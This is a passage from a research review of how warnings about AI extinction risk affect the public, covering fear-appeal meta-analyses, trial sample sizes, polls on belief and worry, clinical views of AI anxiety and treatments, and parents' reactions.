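Psychologists have studied fear appeals about smoking, driving and disease for more than half a century. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared a group that received a frightening message with a group that received a less frightening one or none. The researchers measured how closely people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour matched what the message recommended.

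On average, the more frightening message produced a standardised difference of 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received it agreed with the recommendation more strongly than 61% of the comparison group did. The effect was 0.43 when the message included a statement that people could do something useful and 0.21 when it did not. The effect was also about twice as large for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, as for repeated ones, such as exercising.

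The messages had a much larger effect on fear. In the 71 samples where researchers measured it, the standardised difference was 1.00, more than three times the effect on attitudes and behaviour. Tannenbaum and colleagues warn that this figure applies to those particular messages, not to fear appeals in general. Still, it is a reason to expect that an AI warning could frighten many people without changing what most of them do. The fear might also fade within hours, as researchers usually measured it to check that the message had worked, which doesn't show how long it lasted.

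The meta-analysis found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. It also found no clear difference in effectiveness between very frightening and moderately frightening messages (estimated difference −0.05, confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24). That interval is too wide to confirm or rule out Witte's critical point, beyond which more fear makes people give up.

*Threatening communication*, a rival meta-analysis, challenges the claim that a frightening message works without offering a way out. It included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did, which left six studies. In these, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, with a standardised difference of 0.31. This test is stricter and its result fits Witte's theory better, but with so few studies, one or two more could change the result.

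The 0.29 does not apply directly to plans for children, because it measures whether people did what a message recommended, and Coxon and Hubinger did not recommend childlessness. The samples had an average age of about 23, and more than half consisted of university students. Around four-fifths of the samples answered within a day of the message, and only 27 samples answered more than two weeks later. Many of the outcomes were attitudes or intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a later review, found 54 articles, of which only one measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, adding a fear appeal to information about tetanus did not change how many people got vaccinated.

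Climate change resembles AI more closely than tetanus does, because one person's choices hardly affect the outcome. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was an illustrated "doom and gloom" message, which said that readers had barely begun to imagine "what terrors are possible, even within the lifetime of a young adult today". A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

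Of the 11, the doom message most increased people's stated willingness to share a climate fact on social media, by 12.1% compared with the control group. Participants could also have up to eight real trees planted, one for each page of numbers they searched for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. People who had read the doom message appeared to complete fewer pages of this harder task. The message also appeared to lower support for climate policies among people who started out sceptical or unsure about climate change.

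The treatments that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest to complete, so people may have run out of patience rather than been discouraged by a message of doom. Vlasceanu and colleagues also suggest that a message about an overwhelming danger can make a small step seem pointless. But two of the other treatments that seemed to reduce planting, an appeal to work together and a letter to a future generation, are not especially gloomy, so the time they took is a more likely explanation.

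The sharing result may help explain why warnings such as Coxon's spread so quickly, since people can share something alarming in a second without deciding whether to act on it. The same trial could have shown how much distress the doom message caused. Participants who received it rated how anxious, depressed, scared and helpless they felt about climate change before and after reading it, but the article's main text does not report how those ratings changed.

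### How many people a trial would need

A trial of anxiety after an AI warning would need a few thousand participants, but a trial of births would need tens of thousands. Researchers commonly plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. For a score such as anxiety, the number needed in each group is then

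*n* = 2 × 7.85 / *d*²

where *d* is the standardised difference they want to detect and 7.85 follows from the chosen power and false-alarm rate. If *d* is 0.1, the answer is about 1,570 people per group.

A difference of 0.1 standard deviations is small but could matter for a message that reaches millions. Suppose 10% of people score above some threshold on an anxiety questionnaire, and scores follow a bell curve. If a warning raised everyone's score by 0.1 standard deviations, almost 12% would score above the threshold, though they wouldn't necessarily all have clinical anxiety.

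Whether someone has a child is a yes-or-no outcome, and the number needed in each group depends on the two percentages, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If 10% of the comparison group have a baby during the study and 9% of those who read the warning do, researchers need about 13,500 people per group to detect the difference. Most participants would not have had a baby in that time anyway, so each adds little information.

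| Outcome | Difference to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety score | 0.1 standard deviations | 1,570 |
| Says she intends to have a child | 50% against 45% | 1,560 |
| Has a baby during the study | 10% against 9% | 13,500 |
| Has a baby during the study | 10% against 9.5% | 55,200 |

A fall from 10% to 9% would be a very large effect for one article, because it would mean that one in ten expected births did not happen. If only a fifth of readers took the warning seriously, an effect that large would require half of the people in that group who would otherwise have had a baby to delay or decide against it. A half-point fall is more plausible, but detecting it would take more than 110,000 people in total.

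None of the existing experiments was close to that size. Comparing the 97 people who read the Doomsday packet with the 718 who read the others would reliably detect only a standardised difference of about 0.3 or more. Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment had about 1,200 people per group, assuming equal groups. If it had included an anxiety questionnaire, it could have detected a difference just above 0.1. Even the climate trial, with about 5,000 people for each message, was far too small to detect an effect on births, though it was easily large enough to detect one on anxiety.

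Real studies would need even more people. If the comparison group had come across warnings elsewhere, and this shrank a difference of 0.1 by a third, researchers would need about 3,530 people per group instead of 1,570. Some participants will also drop out. If a quarter left before the end of a study of births, researchers would have to recruit 18,000 per group to finish with 13,500.

Experiments would also have to follow participants for years to measure effects on births. A study that ended after one year would miss most of the effect because of the length of pregnancy, and even after two years it couldn't distinguish births that people had postponed from births they had given up. National birth registers include far more people than any experiment and follow them for decades, but they don't record who has read a warning about AI.

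## Surveys of belief, worry and sleep

Depending on the question, between a quarter and three-quarters of Americans tell pollsters they expect AI to wipe out humanity or are concerned that it might. Respondents are far more varied than the audience for a talk at Harvard, but most of the questions measure belief, not distress or plans.

### How many people think AI could destroy humanity

In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely several predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". Of these, 53% thought it likely that AI will destroy humanity, including 20% who thought it very likely. The published table has no column for people who were unsure, so anyone who had never considered the question apparently had to choose between likely and unlikely.

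Other answers suggest that many people did not hold this view firmly. Only 47% expected AI's effect on humanity to be mostly negative (13% were not sure), fewer than thought AI would probably destroy it. And 61% thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, while 63% thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it. These figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% must have thought both likely, though the two predictions are hard to reconcile.

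The polling firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults a different question for the news site POLITICO on 13–15 September 2026, within a week of Coxon's thread. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity: 17% thought it "almost certain" that it could, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. About half thought that the AI leaders giving such warnings believed them, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. That article's headline overstates the poll's finding, because someone can judge a risk to be moderate without being terrified.

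SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), an essay on the public's response to AI warnings, cites both polls and concludes that the September warnings "did move the numbers". The polls can't show this because they asked different questions. Someone who sees a moderate risk of destruction but thinks it unlikely would count towards the 63% in September and not towards the 53% the previous October.

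Polls that repeat the same question show the trend better. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned that AI might wipe out the human race. The figure was about 43% that November, according to YouGov (2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that a late 2024 survey with almost the same wording found 36%. Concern seems to have fallen in the two years after ChatGPT became famous.

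Concern has since risen again, but not among conservatives. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If people were responding only to news about the technology, concern would probably have changed in both groups. Some may instead be following politicians they trust, since President Trump has dismissed the fear of extinction and several prominent Democrats have not.

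The Pew Research Center has a longer series of surveys on a broader question. It asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. This measures general anxiety about AI, not fear of extinction in particular. According to SmarterArticles, the share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, and TechSpot's *Pew survey* also reports the 52%. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that concern among young adults has kept rising and that more Americans now worry about AI and jobs. Pew's latest survey took place more than two months before Coxon resigned.

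### How the question changes the answer

In 2023 YouGov checked whether the order of its questions had inflated concern about extinction. Just before the extinction question, its first poll, of 20,810 adults, had asked about a pause in AI development and mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics thought this might have frightened people into saying they were concerned. YouGov polled another 1,000 people and moved the question about a pause to the end. It also listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end the human race. One in ten chose that answer, but the share who were concerned stayed at 46%.

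AI ranked fifth among the nine causes on the list, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. Two-thirds of people were concerned that nuclear weapons would end humanity, and the same share were concerned that a world war would. A quarter were concerned about an alien invasion. One in ten were concerned about all nine causes, which suggests that some people will express concern about almost any catastrophe a pollster names.

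Before it mentioned any cause, YouGov also asked people whether they were concerned about the human race coming to an end. Only 43% were, fewer than were concerned about nuclear weapons alone. AI researchers made much the same mistake when they gave one route to catastrophe a higher probability than all routes together. Naming a cause makes the danger easier to imagine, so a poll that asks only about AI will probably find more concern than people would otherwise have expressed.

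In the summer of 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charitable funders, asked 1,452 adults in Britain, without suggesting any dangers, to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. After weighting the answers to match the British population, it estimated that 9% would name AI. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42% and pandemics at 37%.

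When YouGov gave people in Britain a list of causes in 2023 and let them pick up to three, 17% picked AI or robots. That was nearly twice the share who named AI in the Rethink Priorities survey, which offered no list. People in the YouGov poll picked about two causes on average, while most people in the Rethink Priorities survey gave three, so every figure in the YouGov poll should have been lower. The figure for climate change did fall, to 38%. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but fear looking silly. The surveys took place a year apart, so a change in opinion could also explain part of the gap.

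People's answers also seem more moderate when they have to choose a number. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction before 2100 was about 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%. At least half of respondents therefore gave a figure that few people would call "likely".

The magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered American voters in May and June, and 27% said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The highest figure comes from another American poll, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. It found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. This statement is easy to agree with because it requires only that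 a threat be possible.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned |
| POLITICO/Public First, September 2026 | Size of the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity at some point | 53% likely |
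| YouGov, April 2023 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% concerned |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Likelihood that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Rethink Priorities, Britain, summer 2024 | Three likeliest causes of extinction, with no list | 9% name AI |

These results measure different things, so people can cite 73% to show that the public is alarmed or 9% to show that it is indifferent. Questions about concern are also ambiguous. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million might still say she is very concerned because it would be so terrible, while someone who thinks it likely might say she isn't concerned because she has stopped thinking about it.

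### Concern, distress and lost sleep

Most polls give little idea of how intense people's concern is. Last spring, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans to tick every word that described their feelings about advances in AI, and 54% ticked "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". Someone who otherwise never thinks about AI could have ticked all three.

People also tend to see AI as a bigger danger to others than to themselves. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 47% expected a mostly negative effect on humanity, but only 32% expected one on their own lives. The gap was similar in a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults that same month, where 48.6% called AI very or extremely risky for society and 34.7% called it that risky for the average American. Someone who thinks of extinction as happening to "humanity" may find it less upsetting than the possible loss of her own job,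 even though extinction in her lifetime would kill her too.

To measure distress about AI, Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia between July and December 2023 for *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*. They used a questionnaire with 13 yes-or-no statements covering six kinds of existential anxiety, and put the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" before each statement. They reported anxiety about death in 96% of participants, about meaninglessness in 92.7% and about guilt in 87.7%.

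We can't use these percentages to estimate how common such anxiety is in Saudi Arabia. Alkhalifah and colleagues recruited people through social media and used an online form in English, and three-quarters of the participants were 30 or younger. They excluded anyone with a diagnosed mental illness, so they also missed some of the people a warning might affect most. Nearly half of the participants said they did not know about recent AI such as ChatGPT, so it is hard to believe that AI caused their fear of death.

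The scoring also raises the totals. The survey has two or three statements for each kind of anxiety, and judging from the results, one anxious answer was enough to count a person as having that kind. For emptiness, 52% agreed with the anxious statement and 57% rejected the reassuring one, but the reported prevalence was 79%. No statement mentions catastrophe or extinction. Alkhalifah and colleagues describe the guilt result as guilt over possible AI catastrophes, but the statement was "I often feel anxious because of feelings of guilt".

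Some of the answers are so strange that the study may contain an error. Only 18% agreed with the statement "I know life has meaning", and 90% said that they often thought about death and that this made them anxious. Adding AI to the statements may have confused people. Someone may also have swapped the yes and no columns, in which case the correct figures are 82% and 10%. The swap is a guess, but the article does contain at least one labelling mistake, since it lists the same 211 people as single in one table and as married in another.

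Even with perfect data, a yes to one of these statements would not amount to a diagnosis. Clinical anxiety depends on how long the anxiety has lasted and whether it stops people from working, sleeping or looking after their families, and the questionnaire doesn't cover either. The study also had no comparison group that answered the same questions without the mention of AI, so it can't show whether AI adds to the anxiety people already feel.

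Surveys by companies that sell therapy or wellness products deserve still less weight. KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026) reports that one in four Americans feels anxious about AI. The therapy company Thriveworks wrote the article, which also offers coping advice and links to the company's own pages about anxiety and existential dread. The figure may be accurate, but Thriveworks benefits if readers decide their unease needs treatment, and it can choose which questions to ask and which answers to publicise. The article's description of AI anxiety includes worries about jobs, privacy and climate change as well as existential dread, so not all of the one in four can be counted as fearing extinction.

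None of the figures above measures sleep. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 60% of people said they felt more anxious about their finances than a year earlier, and 32% said the government shutdown had caused them more stress or uncertainty. The poll included no similar question about the possibility that AI will destroy humanity.

People often don't know why they slept badly, which weakens a question such as "Has worry about AI kept you awake?" Researchers would do better to ask about sleep first, without mentioning AI, and then compare people who expect extinction with people who don't. If 30% of those who don't expect it sleep badly, a poll the size of Yahoo/YouGov's could reliably detect a difference of about six percentage points between the groups, but not a smaller one. That poll included about 940 people who think AI will probably destroy humanity and 830 who don't. Researchers would also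 learn little from such a comparison about the few people who are badly affected, whom therapists may see individually.

Even if the poll found a difference, it wouldn't show that AI was the cause. Poor sleep can make people more pessimistic, and people who are awake at night have more time to read alarming posts. A survey that followed the same people over time would help to establish whether the poor sleep came first.

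### Plans for children and savings

Young adults, who are the most likely to be deciding whether to have children, are also among the most concerned about extinction. In YouGov's second 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Three in ten adults under 30 thought it at least somewhat likely that the human race would end within ten years, from whatever cause. Anyone who really expected that would have good reason to reconsider having a child, but the poll can't show whether any of them did. None of the AI questions in the Yahoo/YouGov poll was about having children.

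Giving childless people a list of reasons that includes AI could mislead, because more of them will probably choose AI than would mention it unprompted. This happened in British polls about the causes of human extinction, and surveys on climate change and family size face the same problem. Pollsters would learn more by asking people how many children they intend to have, then asking why in their own words, and raising AI only at the end.

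The evidence on money is better, although it concerns jobs and not extinction. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (2026), by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston economists Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, uses a nationally representative survey of about 1,300 American heads of household. It compares the answers that those with jobs gave in December 2024 and December 2025. The share who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings in the following year rose from 11% to 21%.

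About 10% of respondents in December 2025 feared losing their own job because of AI. Workers with this fear were about eight percentage points more likely than other workers to expect to save a smaller share of their income, although economists would normally expect them to save more while they still have a wage. The estimate adjusts for income, other personal circumstances, the year of the survey and whether a person's saving rate had recently fallen. The last adjustment should remove some of the effect of long-running money troubles.

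The cost of living mattered more than AI fears. About 41% of workers said in 2025 that they could no longer afford everything they had bought the year before, and 35% of this group expected to save a smaller share, compared with 11% of other workers. When Chapleau and colleagues accounted for this, the effect of AI fears became slightly smaller and less certain, and was about half as large as the effect of being able to afford less. Workers who had AI fears and could also afford less were the most likely to expect to save less, perhaps because they had nothing left to save.

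The result does not fit the simplest form of Maresca's prediction that people will build up wealth before AI arrives, but it is not a fair test of that model. Workers in the survey reported what share of their income they planned to save, as opposed to spend or invest. A worker who stopped adding to her savings account and bought shares in AI companies would therefore count as saving less, although she would be building up wealth as the model predicts. The model also assumes that nobody is too poor to save.

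The study has other limits. If about 10% of the 1,300 people in the 2025 survey feared for their jobs, that group had at most about 130 people, and the results for men, women and different age groups depend on even fewer. Chapleau and colleagues measured what people expected to save, not what they actually saved. The eight-point difference also doesn't show how Hubinger's 10% would affect pension saving, because people who fear redundancy expect to need money later, while people who fear extinction expect to have no use for it.

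### Why so few people act on the belief

If more than half of Americans think AI will probably destroy humanity, it may seem odd that so few do anything about it. According to SmarterArticles, about 300 people joined a march in London on 28 February 2026 that its organisers called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. The march took place more than six months before Coxon resigned, so its turnout doesn't show how people responded to Coxon. But the turnout was tiny compared with the share of the public who call AI a threat to humanity, and there are several possible explanations.

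Part of the gap may come from the time frames the polls used. Yahoo/YouGov asked about destruction "at some point in the future", and a person who expects it in 500 years has no reason to stop saving for retirement. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 51% thought humanity was likely to end within the next thousand years, but only 18% within the next ten. Even someone who believes Hubinger's figure of about 1% a year could reasonably carry on much as before.

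Low salience, meaning that people rarely have the subject in mind, has the most direct support. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but did not put it in their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, against about 5% of everyone else. These figures come from rounded percentages, so there may be no real difference. Expecting AI to end humanity seems to have had almost no effect on whether voters considered it a priority.

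Open questions give the same impression. Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026) asked Americans in June to name the most important political issue in their own words. The economy came first with 32%, and too few people named AI for it to have its own line in the results. In Britain that month, 88% of adults told the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) that the cost of living was an important issue. When the ONS asked about AI's harms, 81% mentioned fake news, 77% the use of personal data without consent and 63% cybercrime.

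SmarterArticles also cites a Gallup survey from March 2026 in which Americans rated their worry about 16 national problems, none of which was AI. This is weak evidence, because respondents couldn't rate a problem that wasn't on the list. All of these surveys took place before September, and the warnings may have made people think about AI more since then. Jain argues that opinion could change quickly once people see AI's effects in their own lives, as it did on abortion after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

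Another explanation is that many people agree that AI could destroy humanity without being convinced of it. The contradictory answers to Yahoo/YouGov support this, as does the fall from 17% to 9% when British people had to think of AI for themselves, though the British figures come from different people in different years. A pollster could test the explanation properly by randomly giving half of a sample the Yahoo/YouGov question and asking the other half for a probability and a date. Repeating the questions a month later would show how many people still gave the same answer.

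People may also see nothing useful they could do. Witte's model would predict this for a threat that only companies and governments can reduce. It also fits the Quinnipiac poll of Americans, in which 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the people who run those companies. Someone who holds both views may want the government to act but doubt that her own efforts would matter. However, supporting a law in a survey takes no effort, so people who don't care very much could give the same answers.

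These poll results can't show which of those is true because they don't cover whether people thought they could affect the outcome. The best evidence that efficacy matters comes from the experiments on fear appeals that Tannenbaum and colleagues combined. Researchers could run a similar experiment on AI by giving all participants the same warning and telling a random half how to contact their representative about a particular bill. If low efficacy is the obstacle, the researchers should count more letters from that half than from the other.

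## Accounts from therapists, parents and AI researchers

Therapists and journalists have talked to some of the people whom AI has badly frightened, and others have written about their own fear. A national poll reaches few such people and doesn't show what happens to them. In these accounts, fear of extinction made one person lose sleep, led another to stop paying into a pension and led a third to lobby in Washington. But many people who talk to therapists about AI fear something other than extinction, usually losing their work or no longer being useful.

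### What clients tell therapists

Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, told the *New York Times* in early October 2026 that clients' fears about AI had become a regular part of her working day. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) quotes her as saying that she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her "clinical lifetime", and that it affected even clients who don't work in tech.

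Thompson's remark could refer to extinction, jobs or both. Therapists also use "existential" for distress about death, isolation or a lack of meaning, which people can feel without expecting a catastrophe. Elaine Ryan, a psychologist in Ireland, noticed that past clients and readers had begun asking "Where do I fit now?" and what they could offer that AI couldn't. Futurism's *AI Anxiety* describes these as dark existential questions, but they are about being surpassed, and people could ask them even if AI were perfectly safe.

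Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, wrote in the *Deseret News* about "techistential dread", the dizzy feeling of not knowing whether a new technology will help or hurt. This feeling resembles intolerance of uncertainty. The term covers lost opportunities as well as threats to "human thriving", and could apply to a technology as ordinary as a new phone.

A therapist could separate a client's fear of being killed by AI from her fear of being replaced by it by asking her to imagine that her job and income were guaranteed for life. If she would still lie awake, she isn't mainly afraid of losing her job. The therapist could then ask her to imagine that AI would never kill anyone but would do her job better than she does. Some clients will be afraid in both cases. In one message, a parent of two toddlers who works on AI risk ranked AI alongside nuclear war as the greatest threat to the children's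 lives, and also worried about what jobs would be left for them after college.

Coleman expects the number of people who bring these fears to therapy to "rise exponentially in the coming years". To check that, many practices would need to count their clients over time and record which fear each one had.

### When a worry becomes a disorder

So Hye Jo, a psychiatrist at Yeungnam University in South Korea, reviewed the research on AI anxiety for clinicians. Jo (2026), in *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, divides it into five kinds:

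- fear of being unable to learn and keep up with AI
- fear of losing one's job or professional role
- distrust of systems that watch people or make decisions nobody can explain
- unease about machines that seem human
- fear that AI threatens human survival or the safety of future society

Only the last of the five kinds includes fear of extinction. Jo thinks that warnings from prominent experts, news coverage and imagined scenarios can strengthen this fear, and that it may be worse in people who find uncertainty hard to bear or tend to expect the worst. The five kinds can also reinforce one another. For example, a man who can't keep up with new software may start to fear for his job, and his distrust of AI may grow into fear for humanity.

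Jo recommends the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale as a representative measure of the problem. The scale covers anxiety about learning about AI, losing work, depending too heavily on AI or being excluded by it, and human-like machines. It has no separate score for fear of extinction. A client who is terrified that AI will kill her children but is comfortable using it at work could therefore score lower than someone whose only worry is learning about AI.

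Jo describes AI anxiety, which is not a diagnosis, as a response to stress that can worsen a person's existing problems. Jo advises clinicians to ask whether the fear rests on realistic risks or has become persistently excessive, whether the patient avoids work, information or other people because of it, and whether the patient can still consider evidence against the belief. Jo also advises them to look for consequences such as lost sleep, poor performance at work, isolation or thoughts of suicide.

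Clinicians find it hard to judge whether a fear of extinction from AI is excessive. They can tell a patient who is afraid of flying how rarely airliners crash, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI. A patient who puts the risk at 10% within a decade is close to Hubinger's public estimate. A clinician who thinks the true figure is far lower may be right, but can't treat the disagreement as a symptom.

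The effects of the fear are a better guide to whether someone needs treatment. Suppose one woman believes Hubinger's figure, gives money to a campaign and sleeps well, while another puts the risk at 1% but wakes at three every morning to check the news and can no longer concentrate at work. The second woman is more likely to need treatment, although she is less pessimistic. A third client may be convinced that an AI system has singled him out and is sending him messages. Jo's question about evidence matters most for him because, unlike the two women, he may be losing touch with reality.

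To measure severity, Jo suggests standard questionnaires such as the Generalized Anxiety Disorder-7 scale. Respondents rate how often they have had each of seven problems in the past two weeks, scoring zero to three points for each. The last problem is feeling afraid that something awful might happen. Someone who believes the September warnings might score three on that item, but clinicians commonly look more closely at totals of ten or more. Reaching ten would require other symptoms too, such as restlessness, irritability or worry the person couldn't control.

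A client whose fear began in September 2026 has not had it long enough to be diagnosed with generalised anxiety disorder. She might instead have an adjustment disorder, in which distress or impairment starts within three months of an identifiable source of stress. The possibilities Jo lists include an adjustment problem, a passing concern and a flare-up of earlier anxiety or depression.

The research linking AI to psychiatric symptoms is thin. Jo cites a survey of 217 Romanian adults in which stress from AI technology accounted for about 12% of the variation in anxiety and 10% of the variation in depressive symptoms. The survey used a general measure of technology stress. Participants answered it only once, so the link with anxiety may exist because anxious people find the technology more stressful.

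### Treatments borrowed from other anxieties

Jo proposes several treatments for AI anxiety, most of which come from work with other patients. Jo describes no trial of any of them in people who fear extinction, and says that intervention studies on AI anxiety of any kind are limited.

| Treatment | Where researchers have tested it | How it fits a fear of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | Widely, including for generalised anxiety disorder | Can reduce checking and false certainty, but can't establish the true risk |
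| Acceptance and commitment therapy | Several anxiety disorders | Doesn't require the client to change her estimate |
| Meaning-centred psychotherapy | People with advanced cancer | Designed for people facing death, though Jo applies it to lost work |
| Limits on news and screens | Trials of cutting social media use, with mixed results | May break the habit of checking, especially at night |
| Teaching people about AI | Mostly surveys that compare knowledge with anxiety | May not help, since some experts are very frightened |

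Cognitive behavioural therapy helps people notice the thoughts that make them anxious, compare them with the evidence and change what they do in response. In Jo's example, a client who thinks AI will completely replace her job learns to think that it may take over some tasks while her judgment and relationships still matter. When the fear is extinction, a therapist can help a client move from "AI will kill my son" to the more accurate "AI might kill my son, and nobody knows how likely that is", but that thought is still frightening.

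The therapist may do better to focus on the uncertainty. The Quebec researchers who developed the idea of intolerance of uncertainty also built a version of cognitive behavioural therapy around it, which helped people with generalised anxiety disorder in randomised trials. Clients practise leaving questions open, for example by not looking something up or not asking for reassurance. Someone afraid of AI could practise reading one article about a new warning without looking for other experts' replies.

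Jo also recommends gradual exposure, starting with simple uses of AI such as summarising a document. This makes sense for someone who fears being unable to cope with new software, because they can learn that they are able to. But the exposure doesn't test a prediction about extinction, and a very good summary might alarm a client who fears that AI is becoming too powerful.

Teaching people how AI works has a similar problem. Jo cites research in which people who knew more about AI were less anxious about it, but those studies concern AI anxiety in general. Bengio knows as much about AI as almost anyone and has still lost sleep over it. At the start of the Harvard talk, the people who knew the arguments best were not clearly less pessimistic than the others. Education may correct particular mistakes, such as a belief that today's chatbots control nuclear weapons, without removing the wider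 fear.

In acceptance and commitment therapy, a client learns to notice an anxious thought without fighting or obeying it, and to act on what she values. Jo suggests asking, "What meaningful actions can I take today, even if I feel anxious?" A client can answer this whether she puts the risk at 1% or 50%, so the approach is easier to use with different clients than one that depends on correcting their estimates.

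Meaning-centred psychotherapy may have the most relevant history. The psychiatrist William Breitbart and colleagues in New York developed it for people with advanced cancer, whose fear of death was realistic, and in randomised trials it improved their sense of meaning. Jo uses it mainly to help clients stop equating their worth with their jobs. A trial with people who fear extinction might start from the cancer version instead, but it would have to account for clients who think nothing will outlast them, and so can't take comfort, as a dying patient can, in the people and work they leave behind.

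Jo suggests that people choose a few reliable sources, limit time spent on updates and avoid searching before bed or when they are already anxious. Clinicians should also ask whether a client uses chatbots for reassurance. When Kauk tested AI models on how likely AI is to kill everyone, the median answer was 10%, so a client who asks a chatbot that question at night will probably not be reassured.

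Therapists from Thriveworks, whose survey and advice KIRO 7 published, recommend writing in a journal, challenging negative thoughts and focusing on human experiences. A therapist can't tell from her own clients whether a technique works, although the headline has the phrase "what therapists say actually helps". People tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many would improve anyway as news coverage turned to other subjects. A trial would need a comparison group of people with the same fear who waited for treatment.

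### Parents after the September warnings

*Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), a CNN article, describes how Molly Kinder reacted to the AI warnings of September 2026. Kinder knew a great deal about AI and had left her research job at the Brookings Institution to start an organisation concerned with its effects on jobs. She was walking home after taking her children to school in Washington, DC, scrolling through posts in which AI insiders said the technology could cause human extinction. She stopped a block from where she had just hugged her four-year-old goodbye. "I immediately reacted to it as a mother," she said, and she cleared her schedule.

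Kinder's account is good evidence that a warning can cause sudden fear, because she remembers what she was reading when the fear began. It also shows that fear for jobs and fear of extinction can differ within one person. She had studied fear for jobs professionally for years, but fear of extinction made her stop in the street.

The article also features Liz Black, a writer who lives outside Philadelphia. According to *Ebeveynler Yapay Zeka Korkusuyla Yüzleşiyor* (Kalaycı, 2026), a summary for Turkish readers, she thought for a long time about climate change and similar dangers before deciding to have a child. Coming across her mother's remark that life is worth repeating strengthened her decision. When her son was born in the spring of 2023, she had not considered that superintelligent computers might end humanity. The fear is now constantly on her mind. She feels that events are out of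 control and that a small group of people is holding everyone else hostage.

Black didn't know about the danger when she decided to have her son, so her story can't show whether a warning would have changed her mind. She had already considered one global threat and had a child anyway. Someone else might do the same with AI, or might decide against having children because of a second threat. Other mothers in the article were asking in online forums what it meant to have brought children into a world with this risk. They may have been expressing guilt or grief about the children they already had, and their questions don't show whether they planned to have more.

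Some parents have turned to politics. According to Kalaycı, a mother from North Carolina travelled to Washington to ask her representatives to stop the development of AI. Kinder wants mothers to organise and has suggested a group called Mothers Against Catastrophic Risk. The name resembles that of Mothers Against Drunk Driving. A California woman founded that group in 1980 after a drunk driver killed her daughter, and it campaigned successfully for tougher laws.

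In Witte's terms, these women are trying to control the danger. Kinder had unusual advantages, including policy experience, contacts and a job that let her clear her schedule. Black's sense of being a hostage is closer to what Witte's model predicts for people who see no way to act. Joining a campaign might help parents in Black's position even if it achieved little, because they would have something to do and would meet others with the same fear. It might also keep them constantly thinking about the subject. Nobody has compared parents who joined a campaign with similar parents who didn't.

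Public accounts of people who gave up, postponed or hastened having a child because of AI are much harder to find than accounts of worried parents. One of the closest is in a documentary about AI, in which the filmmaker Daniel Roher asks whether this is a good time to bring a child into the world, according to a CalMatters commentary (2026). Roher was already about to become a father, so he was looking for reassurance about a decision he had made. Another is from 2023, when Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, advised people without children to wait until the future of AI was clearer. It isn't known how many followed his advice.

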